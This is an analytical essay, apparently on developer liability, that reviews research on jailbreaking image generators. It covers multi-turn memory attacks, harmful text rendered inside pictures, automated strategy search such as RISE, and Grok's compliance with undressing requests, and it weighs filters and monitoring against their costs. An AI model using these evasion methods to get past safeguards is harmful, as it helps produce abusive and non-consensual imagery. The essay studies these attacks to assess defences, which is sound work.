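Newer methods reportedly need much less time. *AnyBreak* (2026), which appeared in November, moves the prohibited content from the text into an accompanying picture and aims to work on any image generator. It reports that constructing one attack takes 0.017 hours, or about a minute, compared with 8.29 hours for SneakyPrompt and 20.27 hours for another method that uses pictures. The new method's figure may leave out the time spent building the part that every attack reuses, in which case the comparison makes it look faster than it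 is. These figures also measure computer time, whereas the skill goes into writing the program, not leaving it to run overnight.

A developer has its best excuse when an attack of this kind succeeds, at least the first time. The company receives one harmless-looking request from an account with no history of refusals, and it can't have noticed an attack that took place on somebody else's computer. But an image checker or a rule against certain edits can work without detecting the attacker, so a company that relied on the prompt filter alone would have little excuse.

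### Why the success rates can't be ranked

These rates can't be compared directly, because the studies give attackers different goals and different access to the target. Some use human judges and others use detectors, and they count attempts in different ways. The 74% rate for plain rewording and the 43% rate for JANUS, for example, are not enough to conclude that rewording works better or that attackers don't need programs.

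SneakyPrompt is a good test of how much this matters because several later papers ran it for comparison. One of them, *CollageAttack* (Mou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), presents its own attack, which puts harmful text inside pictures. The paper uses 200 hateful statements and reports the number of successes, pictures and attempts separately.

| Test | Image generator | What counts as success | SneakyPrompt's success rate |
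|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | At least one unsafe picture in eight | 0.72% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | At least one unsafe picture in eight | 11.24% |
| *Mind the Gap* | GPT-image-2 | At least one unsafe picture in four | 11.11% or 33.33%, depending on the detector |
| Mou and colleagues | GPT-image-2 | A successful hateful picture, out of 200 attempts | 19.0% |
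| Mustafa and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | At least one unsafe picture in four, averaged over three detectors | 37.89% |
| Mou and colleagues | FLUX.2 | A successful hateful picture, out of 200 attempts | 75.5% |

One method thus scores anywhere from under 1% to over 75%. Part of the range reflects real differences between safeguards. But the two detectors in *Mind the Gap* differed by a factor of three on the same pictures, so one of them must have misjudged many of them. The papers also differ on what access SneakyPrompt needs. *AnyBreak* lists it among methods that require access to a model's internals, while *Mind the Gap* classes it with those that use only the service's replies.

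Comparisons with plain requests are more useful because they show how often a user has to evade safeguards. Only 7 of the 200 undisguised requests that Mou and colleagues submitted to GPT-image-2 succeeded, compared with 88 on FLUX.2, an open-weight model. Someone who gets a hateful picture from GPT-image-2 has therefore very likely tried to get around its safeguards. We can infer little about the user's methods from a hateful picture made with FLUX.2, although a user who asked for one is still to blame for wanting it.

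The comparison also shows that some attacks work less well than simply asking, which takes no skill. On FLUX.2, simply asking succeeded 88 times out of 200, while two of the methods that Mou and colleagues tested succeeded 34 and 37 times. Both methods produced a picture every time, but disguising the request had usually removed the hateful content.

A court could order the same test to find out whether a particular service had been easy to misuse. Testers would submit plain requests of the kind at issue, then simple rewordings of them, to the version of the system that the user had. If the plain requests often succeeded, that would defeat the claim that users had bypassed the safeguards, while a low success rate for both kinds would support it. Developers keep older versions of their systems, or could, and the test would cost very little compared with the lawsuit.

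### Finding a jailbreak and copying one

Most people who use a jailbreak probably didn't invent it. Mustafa and colleagues note that online communities share wordings that work, and some research teams publish their code. Finding an attack can therefore take much more skill than using it.

The success rate of a copied jailbreak depends on the safeguard. *SneakyPrompt* reports that a request that has passed a text-based filter will pass it again until the developer changes the filter. Image checkers were harder to pass a second time because the generator starts from new random noise at every request, so the same words produce a different picture, which the checker may catch. If a service relies on its prompt filter, someone who copies a jailbreak therefore has nearly the same chance of success as the person who invented it.

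Suppose a skilled attacker spends a month finding a prompt that makes an image generator undress people in uploaded photographs, then posts it on a forum, and 500 others paste it into the same service. The developer has the same defence against all 501 victims if the legal test is how sophisticated the method is, but only against the first victim if the test is what each user did, because the other 500 users needed no skill.

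Neither rule seems quite right, because both ignore how long the developer has had to fix the weakness. The developer may have a good excuse for pictures made in the first few hours. If the wording still works three weeks after it became public, the fact that it took a month to find is no longer an excuse.

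## What carries over from jailbreaks of language models

A developer can learn of a weakness before anyone attacks its own system, because people may already have exploited it elsewhere. Users shared jailbreaks on social media soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, and the 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues traces research on jailbreaking other generative models back to work on language models. People who blame developers can therefore argue that a company should have expected its image generator to fail in ways that chatbots already had. This argument is strongest against OpenAI, Google and xAI, which run chatbots themselves.

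A language model jailbreak carries over to an image generator only if both systems have the same weakness. Chatbots and image generators refuse requests in different ways, and some attacks that defeat a chatbot have little effect on an image generator.

### Where the two kinds of jailbreak differ

Developers train a chatbot's language model to refuse harmful requests itself, by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding it for answers that people prefer. Image generators often get no such training, so they draw whatever prompt reaches them and rely on separate filters to block harmful requests.

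*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that both chat and make pictures, and recorded where each commercial system's refusals came from. When GPT-5 refused to write something, the model itself usually declined. When GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 refused to make a picture, the refusal always came from a block in the surrounding system. Such blocks also produced most of Gemini's refusals to write text.

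Users often jailbreak a chatbot through a kind of persuasion, giving it a role to play or a story in which the forbidden answer seems acceptable. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability*, point out that an image generator has no persona to adopt. A chatbot can also treat a story as background and still answer the question, while an image generator draws the story as well. For example, a request for a dragon inside a long story about a museum guard may produce a picture of a museum.

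A text attack succeeds once the chatbot gives a usable answer, though some services also screen answers. An image attack has to get past both the prompt filter and the image checker. Harm is also harder to recognise in a picture. A reader can usually tell whether a text explains how to do something dangerous, but the harm in a picture may depend on who is in it, what the viewer knows and what words appear beside it.

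In *UniSAFE*, GPT-5 produced harmful output for 6.2% of written requests for text and 26.4% of written requests for pictures. For Gemini 2.5, the figures were 36.4% and 44.0%. The text and picture requests covered different subjects, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a company can't assume that its chatbot's safety training also prevents harmful pictures.

### Image tools behind chat models

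Putting an image generator behind a chat model exposes it to weaknesses of the chat model, including its memory. A chat service keeps track of the conversation so that users can refine a picture step by step. Zhao and colleagues describe the process with a formula:

picture = F_out(M(Mem(F_in(Q))))

Here Q is the user's series of messages, F_in the prompt filter, Mem the memory, M the image generator and F_out the image checker. The prompt filter checks each message as it arrives, and the memory combines them afterwards. In the children's drawing service, a child might ask for a lizard on a castle, then for wings, then for fire coming out of its mouth. Every message passes the filter, and the third picture shows a dragon. Programmers who send single requests directly to an image model usually get no such memory, so the weakness mainly affects chat services.

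Zhao and colleagues adapted Chain-of-Attack, an existing multi-turn attack on chatbots, to image tools. They compared it with their own multi-turn attack, which they designed to preserve the meaning of the original request. They also ran SneakyPrompt, which puts everything into one request.

| Attack | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Attack, from chatbots | 9.3% | 12.0% | 17.7% |
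| SneakyPrompt, in a single request | 18.7% | 21.7% | 27.3% |
| Multi-turn attack designed for pictures | 48.0% | 52.3% | 56.7% |

The exact rates are uncertain because a language model judged the pictures, but the gaps are large. Earlier attacks on chatbots gave developers good reason to expect that people would spread a forbidden request over several messages, but they were a poor guide to how well this would work. A developer that had tried only the chatbot attack would have found a much smaller problem.

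The attack splits a forbidden request across several messages, and the pieces appear together only in the image. Image checkers stopped it more often than prompt filters did. On a system the researchers built, it succeeded 45.3% of the time on average against prompt filters alone, 34.6% against image checkers alone and 33.6% against both.

That advantage shrinks when no single picture is harmful. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) describes tests in which five commercial image generators illustrated stories over several turns. Every request and picture looked harmless alone, but the sequence expressed hatred. Between 80.4% and 99.0% of the completed stories conveyed the hateful meaning. The best existing detector caught only about two thirds of such stories, even when it received all the pictures together. A monitor that followed the whole conversation caught 97.3% of the stories requested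 through text alone and 92.6% of those that began with a picture from the user, with almost no false alarms. Only the company running the service can use such a monitor, because it has the conversation.

### Harmless pictures with harmless captions

A drawing of a snail holding a sign that reads "Our accounts team" mocks the accounts team, though the snail and the sign are each harmless alone. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied much more harmful combinations in *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*. They wrote 1,400 requests for scenes containing a short text, covering hate speech, physical harm, fraud and pornography, and discarded any request whose scene or text was harmful alone. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) published the study in July 2025.

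The researchers tested nine image generators and also measured how well each one spelled. The last column shows how much of the requested text each generator rendered correctly, counting partial matches.

| Image generator | Harmful pictures | Text spelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 7.4% | 3.3% |
| DALL·E 2 | 25.1% | 4.9% |
| GlyphControl | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 38.2% | 16.4% |
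| Stable Diffusion XL | 44.4% | 18.5% |
| DeepFloyd | 59.1% | 37.0% |
| Proteus | 62.9% | 31.4% |
| DALL·E 3 | 68.2% | 50.4% |
| OpenDalle | 69.1% | 48.4% |

The generators that spelled better generally produced more harmful pictures. Safe Latent Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion modified to avoid unsafe content, was the safest mainly because its text was nearly illegible. Generators have since become much better at text, so a developer that improves its system's spelling should expect it to produce more harmful pictures.

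The rates for OpenAI's two systems count only pictures that passed the company's filter. That filter let through 76.9% of DALL·E 3's pictures, so about 52% of all requests to DALL·E 3 produced a harmful picture. GPT-4o judged the results and agreed with human labels on only 74.3% of a sample of 482 pictures, so small differences between generators mean little.

Ordinary filters did little better than blocking nothing. The researchers mixed the 1,400 harmful requests with 5,600 harmless ones, so a prompt filter that never blocked anything would have been right 80% of the time. The best prompt filter in the main comparison, OpenAI's moderation tool, was right 80.3% of the time in its best category. Image checkers did slightly better, with the best one classifying 65.0% of the hate-speech pictures correctly, compared with 59.9% for letting everything through.

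These safeguards fail because they look for a forbidden word or a forbidden scene, and the requests contain neither. To catch these requests, a filter would have to work out what the words mean next to the picture. The researchers also sent 44 of the hate-speech requests to each of three commercial services, which had the same trouble. Midjourney rejected none, Gen-2 rejected 4.5% and Leonardo.AI rejected 11.4%. Between 24.4% and 39.7% of the returned pictures were hateful.

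### Harmful text inside pictures

A chatbot may refuse to write dangerous instructions while an image generator from the same company draws a poster that contains them. Xie, Zeng and colleagues reported this weakness in *TYPO* (July 2026). They submitted 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection written to test chatbots, to one of Google's Gemini image models, asking once for text and once for a picture of text. The model complied more often with the picture version in all eight categories, with an average gap of 43.8%. This figure may exaggerate the difference, because the picture version asked for the words of the request to appear, and some pictures may have repeated the request without answering it.

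The main experiment used a stricter test, counting a picture as a success only if GPT-5 rated its text at least 4 out of 5 for being harmful and usable. The researchers' program disguised each request, chose how the text would look, and tried again if it failed. It succeeded on 91% to 97% of requests across GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro, Qwen-Image-2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite, in fewer than three rounds on average. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-5 more than 95% of the time.

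No plain requests succeeded on GPT-Image-2, while 9% to 15% did on Nano Banana Pro and Qwen-Image-2, and 29% to 34% did on Seedream. A success on GPT-Image-2 therefore suggests deliberate evasion, as it does with hateful pictures.

Attacks that researchers had designed for chatbots also worked well. The strongest of them, AutoDAN-Turbo, averaged 81.3% on the AdvBench requests, compared with 61.0% for the strongest earlier attack designed for image generators and 25.3% for SneakyPrompt. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse, probably because the goals differ. The wording that persuades a chatbot spoils the picture when the harm is in a scene, but when the harm is in written text, the attacker wants the same thing from an image generator as from a chatbot.

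Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had already reported this weakness in April, in *Reading Between the Pixels*, although Xie and colleagues describe it as previously unreported. The attack in *Reading Between the Pixels* succeeded 65.57% of the time on average across seven image generators. The paper explains that the usual safeguards miss the output because the image generator composes the harmful text. The request need not contain that text, so a prompt filter may find only a description of an ordinary scene. An image checker built to detect nudity or violence doesn't flag a picture of a noticeboard or a classroom.

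Xie and colleagues tested publicly available safeguards against their own attack on GPT-Image-2:

| Safeguard | What it checks | Share of the attack it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Forbidden words in the request | 95% |
| Perplexity filter | Unnatural wording in the request | 96% |
| CLIP filter | What the picture shows | 95% |
| Q16 filter | Whether the picture looks inappropriate | 78% |
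| Text reader, ordinary layout | Words extracted from the picture | 9% |
| Text reader, hardest unusual layout | Words extracted from the picture | 81% |

The text reader extracts the words from a picture and passes them to a language model for judgment. It caught 91% of the pictures with ordinary layouts, which suggests that reading the text would stop many attempts. It did much worse on text that people could read but the software could not. Reading the text also wouldn't solve the snail problem, because the words on the sign are harmless.

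A picture, such as a forged record or a fake payment page, can also be useful for harm without containing forbidden instructions. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) sent 669 requests for such material to 11 current image generators, which refused 2.45% of them on average. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%. It had produced nothing that counted as a success from the plain requests in *TYPO*, so the kind of request evidently matters a great deal. Five unsafe-content detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful pictures. People also rated pictures as more helpful for the harmful purpose than the same content in text, which weakens the defence that a poster adds nothing to what a chatbot could have written.

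### How much warning developers had

The argument from prior warning is strongest for attacks over several turns. The chat model's memory makes these attacks possible, and people had already used the same approach on chatbots. A company that connects a chat model to an image generator can hardly say it didn't expect the weakness to carry over.

The argument is nearly as strong for harmful text in pictures. By 2023 researchers had shown that chatbots able to read pictures could be vulnerable to harmful requests sent as pictures of text. *TYPO* exploits the same weakness in reverse, by getting image generators to print harmful text. A company whose chatbot refuses to write certain instructions already considers them harmful, so it had good reason to check whether its image generator would print them. Developers have also had a direct warning since April 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images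 2.5 in September, two months after *TYPO* reported its results on GPT-Image-2, so it can't claim to be surprised if the same attack works on the newer system.

Chatbots' answers were mostly text, so they gave much less warning that a harmless picture and a harmless caption could be harmful together. That warning came from social media. The Hateful Memes Challenge, which Zhu and colleagues cite, tested in 2020 whether software could recognise hate that appears only when a picture and its words are read together. The clearest warning about sexual edits of real people's photographs came from the undressing apps already on sale.

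A developer might object that these warnings were too general, because knowing that people would attack image generators somehow doesn't let a company prepare for every possible attack. The objection is fair when the warning is only that users reword requests, since this doesn't identify a particular fault. It is weaker when researchers have described how a fault arises and measured how often attacks that exploit it succeed, as Zhao and colleagues did for memory.

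Under Learned Hand's test, a warning raises the probability of harm that a careful developer should assume. Suppose a weakness could cause $10 million of harm and a check that prevents it would cost $500,000. If the developer reasonably puts the probability at 1%, the expected harm is $100,000, which is less than the cost of the check, so the developer may leave it out. If attacks on chatbots give the developer reason to raise the probability to 20%, the expected harm is $2 million and leaving out the check is careless.

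Developers have a better defense when no reliable check exists. Chatbot companies have known about jailbreaks since 2022, and people still jailbreak their systems, so a warning doesn't mean anyone knows how to prevent the failure. That may excuse a company for missing some attacks, but not for failing to test. The program in *TYPO* cost less than $0.04 per harmful request on GPT-Image-2, so a developer could try 1,000 requests on a new system for about $40.

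## Whether developers can prevent these failures

When an image generator fails, its developer usually replies that no filter is perfect. Critics say companies could provide more protection than they do. In June 2026 the BBC asked OpenAI about violent and sexual pictures that the security firm Mindgard had obtained from ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had multiple layers of protection and had just added more, but Mindgard said small changes to the wording of its prompts still worked, according to MyJoyOnline's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

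In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) ran one attack program against several commercial services and counted how many of its prompts produced an explicit nude picture. While the program was still searching for good wordings, 1.5% of its prompts worked on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 40.1% worked on Leonardo.ai. Even the better-protected service failed sometimes, but Leonardo.ai failed more than 26 times as often, so a company's protections can fall far short of what is already possible.

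The harder question is how much each further safeguard would prevent, and how many harmless pictures it would cost.

### Filters that judge intent

A prompt filter built on a language model checks the whole request against the company's rules. The developer has to run a second model on every request, and users wait a little longer.

*Mind the Gap* found that such filters stop more disguised requests than simpler ones do. Their main weakness is that they can't confirm a user's intent from the text, so they can't check whether a claimed professional purpose is real.

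AI or Not's *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026) reports tests of 16 commercial systems in which 69 of 75 attempts produced a fake identity document of some quality. All 16 complied when the request claimed a legitimate purpose, including some that had refused the plain request. AI or Not sells software for detecting AI-generated content, so it benefits from alarming results, and its headline misreports 92% of attempts as 92% of models. The weakness is still believable, because a filter cannot check whether a stated purpose is true.

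A developer can avoid guessing at users' intent by banning a type of image outright. A ban on realistic passports would stop a fraudster with a convincing cover story, but it would also stop a film crew that needs a prop.

The audit also supports the critics more directly. ChatGPT and Recraft v4 refused to make identity documents of children in their consumer apps, but made them when the same requests came through the API. Both companies had a working safeguard and did not apply it to the API. They could reply that businesses using the API have legitimate needs and can add their own checks, but this is a weak reason for generating children's identity documents.

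### Removing a concept from the generator

Concept erasure aims to remove a generator's ability to draw a forbidden thing. If it worked perfectly, disguising a request would be pointless. Some methods continue training the generator until a request for the forbidden concept produces something neutral. Others calculate a direct change to selected parameters, which takes much less computing.

Both approaches still involve a trade-off. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that some training methods resist attacks well but damage pictures of unrelated things and need a prohibitive amount of computing, while direct edits need little computing but often fail under attack. *Bi-Erasing* (2025) likewise found that many methods preserve picture quality but leave the erasure weaker and easier to defeat. Each paper reports that its own method does better at both erasure and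 picture quality, but papers that introduce a method usually report this, so independent tests would be more convincing.

The trade-off probably exists because a generator doesn't store each concept in one place. Its representation of nude bodies overlaps with those of swimmers, statues and medical drawings. Removing dragons from the children's drawing service might also worsen its drawings of lizards and dinosaurs.

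The measured success of erasure also depends heavily on who or what judges the pictures. *VisualErase* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the picture contains recognisable explicit anatomy, and its results differ substantially from those of a nudity detector alone. A company that says it has removed nudity from its generator should therefore explain how it checked.

Erasing nudity from an image generator would help against undressing edits, since the generator has to supply the body. Erasing a person's face from the generator can't protect them from these edits, because the user uploads the face. A company that sells adult content, as xAI does, also has a commercial reason not to erase nudity.

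### Checking the finished picture

An image checker examines only the finished image, so it doesn't depend on the wording of the request. The developer still pays to generate images that the checker rejects, but the checker's mistakes are a bigger problem.

Kharlapenko and colleagues measured those mistakes for five detectors. Members of the team labelled pictures by hand, and the researchers compared each detector's verdicts with the labels. These are the results for sexual pictures from GPT-Image-2:

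| Detector | Explicit pictures it caught | Flagged pictures that people agreed were explicit |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 95% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with detailed written criteria | 71% | 68% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 57% | 63% |
| NudeNet | 24% | 71% |
| Q16-CLIP | 19% | 80% |

The detector that caught nearly all the explicit pictures was wrong about two thirds of the pictures it flagged. The two that were right most often missed at least three quarters of the explicit pictures. These pictures were hard cases because they had already passed OpenAI's own safeguards. A detector would do better on ordinary pictures, but attackers send hard cases like these.

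Even a much better checker would block many harmless pictures, because most pictures are harmless. Suppose a service makes a million pictures a day and one in a thousand is prohibited. A checker that catches 90% of the prohibited pictures and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would block 900 prohibited pictures and 9,990 harmless ones. About 92% of the pictures it blocked would be harmless.

Most users of that service would hardly notice, but people whose ordinary work resembles prohibited content would. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone in the lingerie and sleepwear trade complained that the system had begun to reject product pictures it used to make. A later post, *Nano Banana Pro*, apparently by the same person, said the blocking had continued for weeks. Two posts aren't enough to show how often this happens.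 *SafeEditor* (2025) compared common filters on requests and pictures, and found that they could be very over-cautious with harmless images. It proposes editing a doubtful picture until it is acceptable rather than withholding it, so a swimwear shop might get a more modest photograph instead of an error message.

A developer can make a checker stricter by changing one number. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran FLUX.2, an open-weight image generator, behind OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores how sexual a picture is and blocks it above a chosen score. When they lowered that limit from a lenient 0.85 to 0.05, the share of explicit pictures from one older attack fell from 13.0% to zero. Another attack, RISE, still succeeded with about 2.9% of its prompts at 0.05. A limit that low presumably also blocks many beach scenes and classical paintings, which is the usual reason not to choose it.

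Adding more safeguards may also help less than expected, since a request that gets past one may be likely to get past the next. The multi-turn attack by Zhao and colleagues did almost as well against a prompt filter and an image checker together as against an image checker alone.

### Refusing edits of real people's photographs

To enforce a rule against undressing anyone in an uploaded photograph, a system only has to recognise that the edit would remove clothes or make the picture sexual. It doesn't have to guess the user's purpose or the person's identity. The drawbacks fall mostly on users such as swimwear shops.

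Companies other than xAI already prevent these failures much of the time, as journalists found when they tested xAI's chatbot, Grok. xAI had limited the tool in January 2026 after it made many sexual pictures of real people. After X announced the new limits, nine Reuters reporters asked Grok for such pictures. Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, reported that the chatbot still sometimes produced sexualized images.

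The reporters, six men and three women, uploaded photographs of themselves in ordinary clothes, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian news site. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok fulfilled 45 of their 55 requests. In 31 cases the reporters had warned that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the pictures would be used to humiliate the person. In a later round Grok fulfilled 29 of 43 requests. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*.

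The requests succeeded 82% of the time in the first round and 67% in the second, but with so few requests the drop could be chance. The reporters had consented to the use of their own photographs, so the test harmed nobody. They told Grok, however, that the people pictured had not consented, and they did not disguise their requests. A filter that judges intent is weakest when users falsely claim a good purpose. The reporters openly stated a bad one, so their requests should have been easier to catch.

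After the January limits, Grok's public account on X no longer produced sexualised pictures in the same numbers, as Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* noted. But the private chatbot still made them, so the change did more to hide the problem than to solve it. xAI could argue that "sexualised" is a broad word and that some of the pictures were mild. It would be hard to argue that the technology wasn't ready, because rival systems refused such requests.

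The rule has gaps even at companies that enforce it. Mindgard got ChatGPT to put real people's faces on nude bodies. After OpenAI said it had fixed this, Mindgard showed the BBC a new picture made by another method. Attackers can also put instructions in a picture they upload for editing. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (2026) reports that such attacks, with no harmful text in the request, succeeded up to 80.9% of the time on Google's Nano Banana Pro and 70.1% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. To enforce the rule, a developer has to check the picture the system is about to return as well as what the user typed.

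### Monitoring and suspending accounts

Account monitoring looks for patterns of misuse over days or weeks, while the other safeguards check a single request or conversation. For example, OpenAI says it uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for signs of biological misuse of its image tools, and suspends some accounts when the misuse continues.

Account monitoring is well suited to stopping automated attacks. On each of its main target services, RISE made up to 2,500 attempts to generate a picture while searching for good wordings, and 1,500 more with the best ones. In the search on GPT-Image-2, about 820 of some 830 prompts failed to produce an explicit picture. A company that reviewed accounts after a hundred such failures could have stopped the program before it found its best wordings. The team completed the search on all three services, so the services' monitoring was evidently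 not strict enough to prevent it, unless the team had permission or spread its attempts over several accounts.

Monitoring can't prevent the first prohibited picture, though, and a suspended user can open another account. The Bentonville photographer allegedly opened four. Requiring a payment card makes this harder but excludes people who can't or won't provide one.

Monitoring also means keeping people's requests and sometimes looking at their private photographs. Companies will suspend some people by mistake, and novelists, nurses and safety researchers are more likely than most to send requests that look suspicious. A person who loses an account may lose years of work with it, so a sensible company would have a human review the case first, at least when the images the person obtained were harmless.

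### Open-weight models

Since most of these safeguards don't come with a downloaded model, the developer's main choices come before release: which pictures to train on, whether to erase concepts, how to test the model, and whether to publish it at all.

AI Forensics, the nonprofit that counted Grok's pictures, tested the nine most popular image-editing models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Seven complied with the same plain request to make a woman topless, according to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*. The researchers didn't try to bypass any safeguards.

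The researchers also set up pages that looked like image editors but never produced a picture, and recorded what visitors asked for. In seven days they received more than 1,000 requests. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were to undress the person in the picture. Nearly 7% of the undressing requests involved children. People who look for a little-known editing tool may be unusually likely to want something that ChatGPT refuses, so these shares can't be applied to image editing in general. But a developer that publishes an unrestricted editing model can expect many such users.

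The most durable precaution is to leave explicit pictures out of the training data, because the protection then does not depend on a filter that users can delete. Someone can still train the model further on nudity, but that takes pictures, computing power and some knowledge, whereas removing an add-on checker takes very little. The drawback is that the model draws bodies somewhat less accurately. Developers may object that their restraint is useless if a competitor publishes an unrestricted model the next week. This is partly true, but every developer could make the same excuse, and users tend to choose whatever is popular and easy to run, which may not be the unrestricted model.

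Hugging Face also lets people run models on its website, on pages called Spaces, where it can apply the same safeguards as an online developer. Paul Bouchaud, who led the research, said that people who set up Spaces could choose whether to add safeguards and many had not. AI Forensics wants Hugging Face to check both requests and pictures on every Space, though the company can't do this for copies of models that people run at home.

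Attackers can also use open-weight models against online services. RISE writes its prompts with Qwen3-32B, a downloaded language model that someone else had modified to stop it refusing requests. No matter how carefully OpenAI and Google guard their own models, they therefore also have to defend against attackers who use other companies' models.

### White Circle's RISE study

Most earlier attack programs reword one blocked request at a time, or train a language model on the requests that worked. On well-protected services, so few requests work that these programs have almost nothing to learn from. RISE, developed by researchers at the company White Circle, instead improves strategies, which are general instructions for writing requests. A language model revises a strategy and then follows it to write prompts for several different scenes. The program sends the prompts to the service, scores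 the pictures, and keeps revising the strategies that did best. In a second phase, it uses the five best strategies without changing them.

The judging rule is stricter than in most earlier studies. The team tries each prompt three times and counts it as a success if at least one picture is an explicit nude. Gemini 2.5 Flash picks out candidates, which team members then sort into no or weak violation, borderline, and explicit.

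| Service | Success rate during the search | Success rate with the five best strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.ai | 40.1% | Not run |
| DALL·E 3 | 5.16% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 5.72% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 1.52% | 3.27% |

Without the human check, the rate would have been 24.44% for DALL·E 3 and 5.06% for GPT-Image-2. But the checkers had an interest in the result, and outsiders can't repeat the labelling because the team withholds the unsafe pictures. Annotators' agreement on nudity was moderate, at 0.46 to 0.57 out of a possible 1.

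Older attacks did much worse under the same rule. SneakyPrompt and two others got no explicit pictures from DALL·E 3. Another had succeeded on 17 of 33 prompts according to the detector it was built around, but under the stricter judging it produced 3 explicit pictures in 990 attempts. The team rebuilt some of these attacks from their published descriptions, so the originals might do somewhat better. Even so, developers have a point when they complain that published success rates exaggerate the danger, at least for nudity on commercial services.

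Developers have less reason to be satisfied with their results on other kinds of content. On GPT-Image-2, the estimated attack success rate was 31.0% for hate and 19.1% for graphic violence. These estimates are rougher because people agree less about whether a picture is hateful or violent. For example, a red liquid may be blood or paint, depending on what is beside it.

EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reported the results that drew the most attention, which were RISE's higher success rates on newer models. RISE succeeded in 20.7% of its attempts on Nano Banana 2.1, compared with 9.5% on Nano Banana 2. It succeeded in 7.8% of its attempts on GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, one of the two models in OpenAI's September release, compared with 3.3% on GPT-Image-2.

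The team can conclude that its program got explicit pictures more than twice as often from the newer models. If each model received the usual 1,500 attempts, or 500 prompts, the OpenAI rates mean about 39 successes against 16, a larger gap than chance variation between prompts would normally produce. But the prompts come from only five strategies, and one unusually good strategy could account for much of the difference. The team also found that strategies discovered on one service can give a later search a head start on another, which would favour the attacker on whichever model was tested later. Repeating the whole search several times on each model would show how much of the gap was due to chance.

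The study doesn't show why the newer models did worse, as EURweb notes. OpenAI may have loosened its filters, or the filters may be just as good and the new generator may be better at following indirect wording that the old one misunderstood. Outsiders can't tell which, because they see only the combined result of the filters and the generator. OpenAI could find out by testing each generator with the other's safeguards.

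The results also do not establish that the newer systems are less safe in general. In OpenAI's own test, Flare would have shown users a prohibited picture for 1.04% of the prompts designed to produce sexual content, compared with 2.07% for the previous version. These percentages are consistent with two and four failures in a set of 193 prompts, far too few to establish an improvement. OpenAI also used a fixed set of prompts, while RISE keeps generating new ones, so a company can get better at stopping the prompts in its own test while getting worse at stopping new ones.

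### What twenty tries add up to

A rate of 3.3% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 3.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.967²⁰, or about 49%. That chance rises to about 80% at Flare's 7.8% rate and about 99% at Nano Banana 2.1's 20.7%. Each try is a prompt with three pictures, so twenty tries means sixty pictures. The prompts come from a program that had already made up to 2,500 attempts to learn what works, so someone typing ideas by hand would probably start from a much lower rate.

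The tries are probably not independent, because they resemble one another. If one strategy in five succeeds 16.5% of the time and the other four never do, the average success rate is still 3.3%. A person who picks one strategy at random and uses it for all twenty tries has only about a 19% chance of success, because four times out of five they pick one that never works. But people who share the working strategy on a forum all have a 16.5% chance on each try.

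The success rate can also change between attempts. It rises as a user learns from refusals, and falls to zero if the company notices the refusals and closes the account or fixes the weakness. The 49% is therefore a fair illustration of why a small rate doesn't mean a small danger, but a poor prediction of any particular person's chance of success.

Whether attempts are independent matters less for the company. If 10,000 people each make one attempt with a 3.3% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 330, even if the attempts are related. Dependence only changes how unevenly the successes fall. A developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards should look at this expected total, which grows as more people use its service.

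### Reasonable care when the rate is never zero

White Circle's attacks succeeded at least some of the time against every commercial service it tested, so a court that required a success rate of zero would be setting a standard that none of them met. A maximum rate, such as 2%, would be simple but unfair, because the result depends on the attack and the type of image. GPT-Image-2 would fail that standard under RISE but pass it under many weaker attacks, and its rate for hateful images is nearly ten times its rate for nudity. A company could also lower its rate by choosing an easy test.

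A better question is whether the developer left out a precaution that was worth its cost, which is Learned Hand's test. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a month at RISE's level of skill. If the success rate rises from 3.3% to 7.8%, they get 450 more abusive pictures. At $5,000 of harm each, as in the earlier example, that is $2.25 million of additional harm a month. A stricter checker that brought the rate back down would be worth using even if it annoyed customers and lost the company $500,000 a month as a result, so a company that knew this and left it out would be careless.

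Some precautions don't require a perfect filter and cost so little that developers hardly need to weigh the expense. A photo-editing service should refuse a plain request to undress someone, especially when the user says that the person doesn't consent. Grok failed to refuse such requests in at least two thirds of cases. If a company refuses a request in its app, it should also refuse it through its API, unless it has a good reason to treat businesses differently. Before replacing a model, it should run the same automated search for jailbreaks on the old and new versions, and find the cause if the new one does much worse. RISE needed about 4,000 attempts per service, which is very few for a company that serves millions of users.

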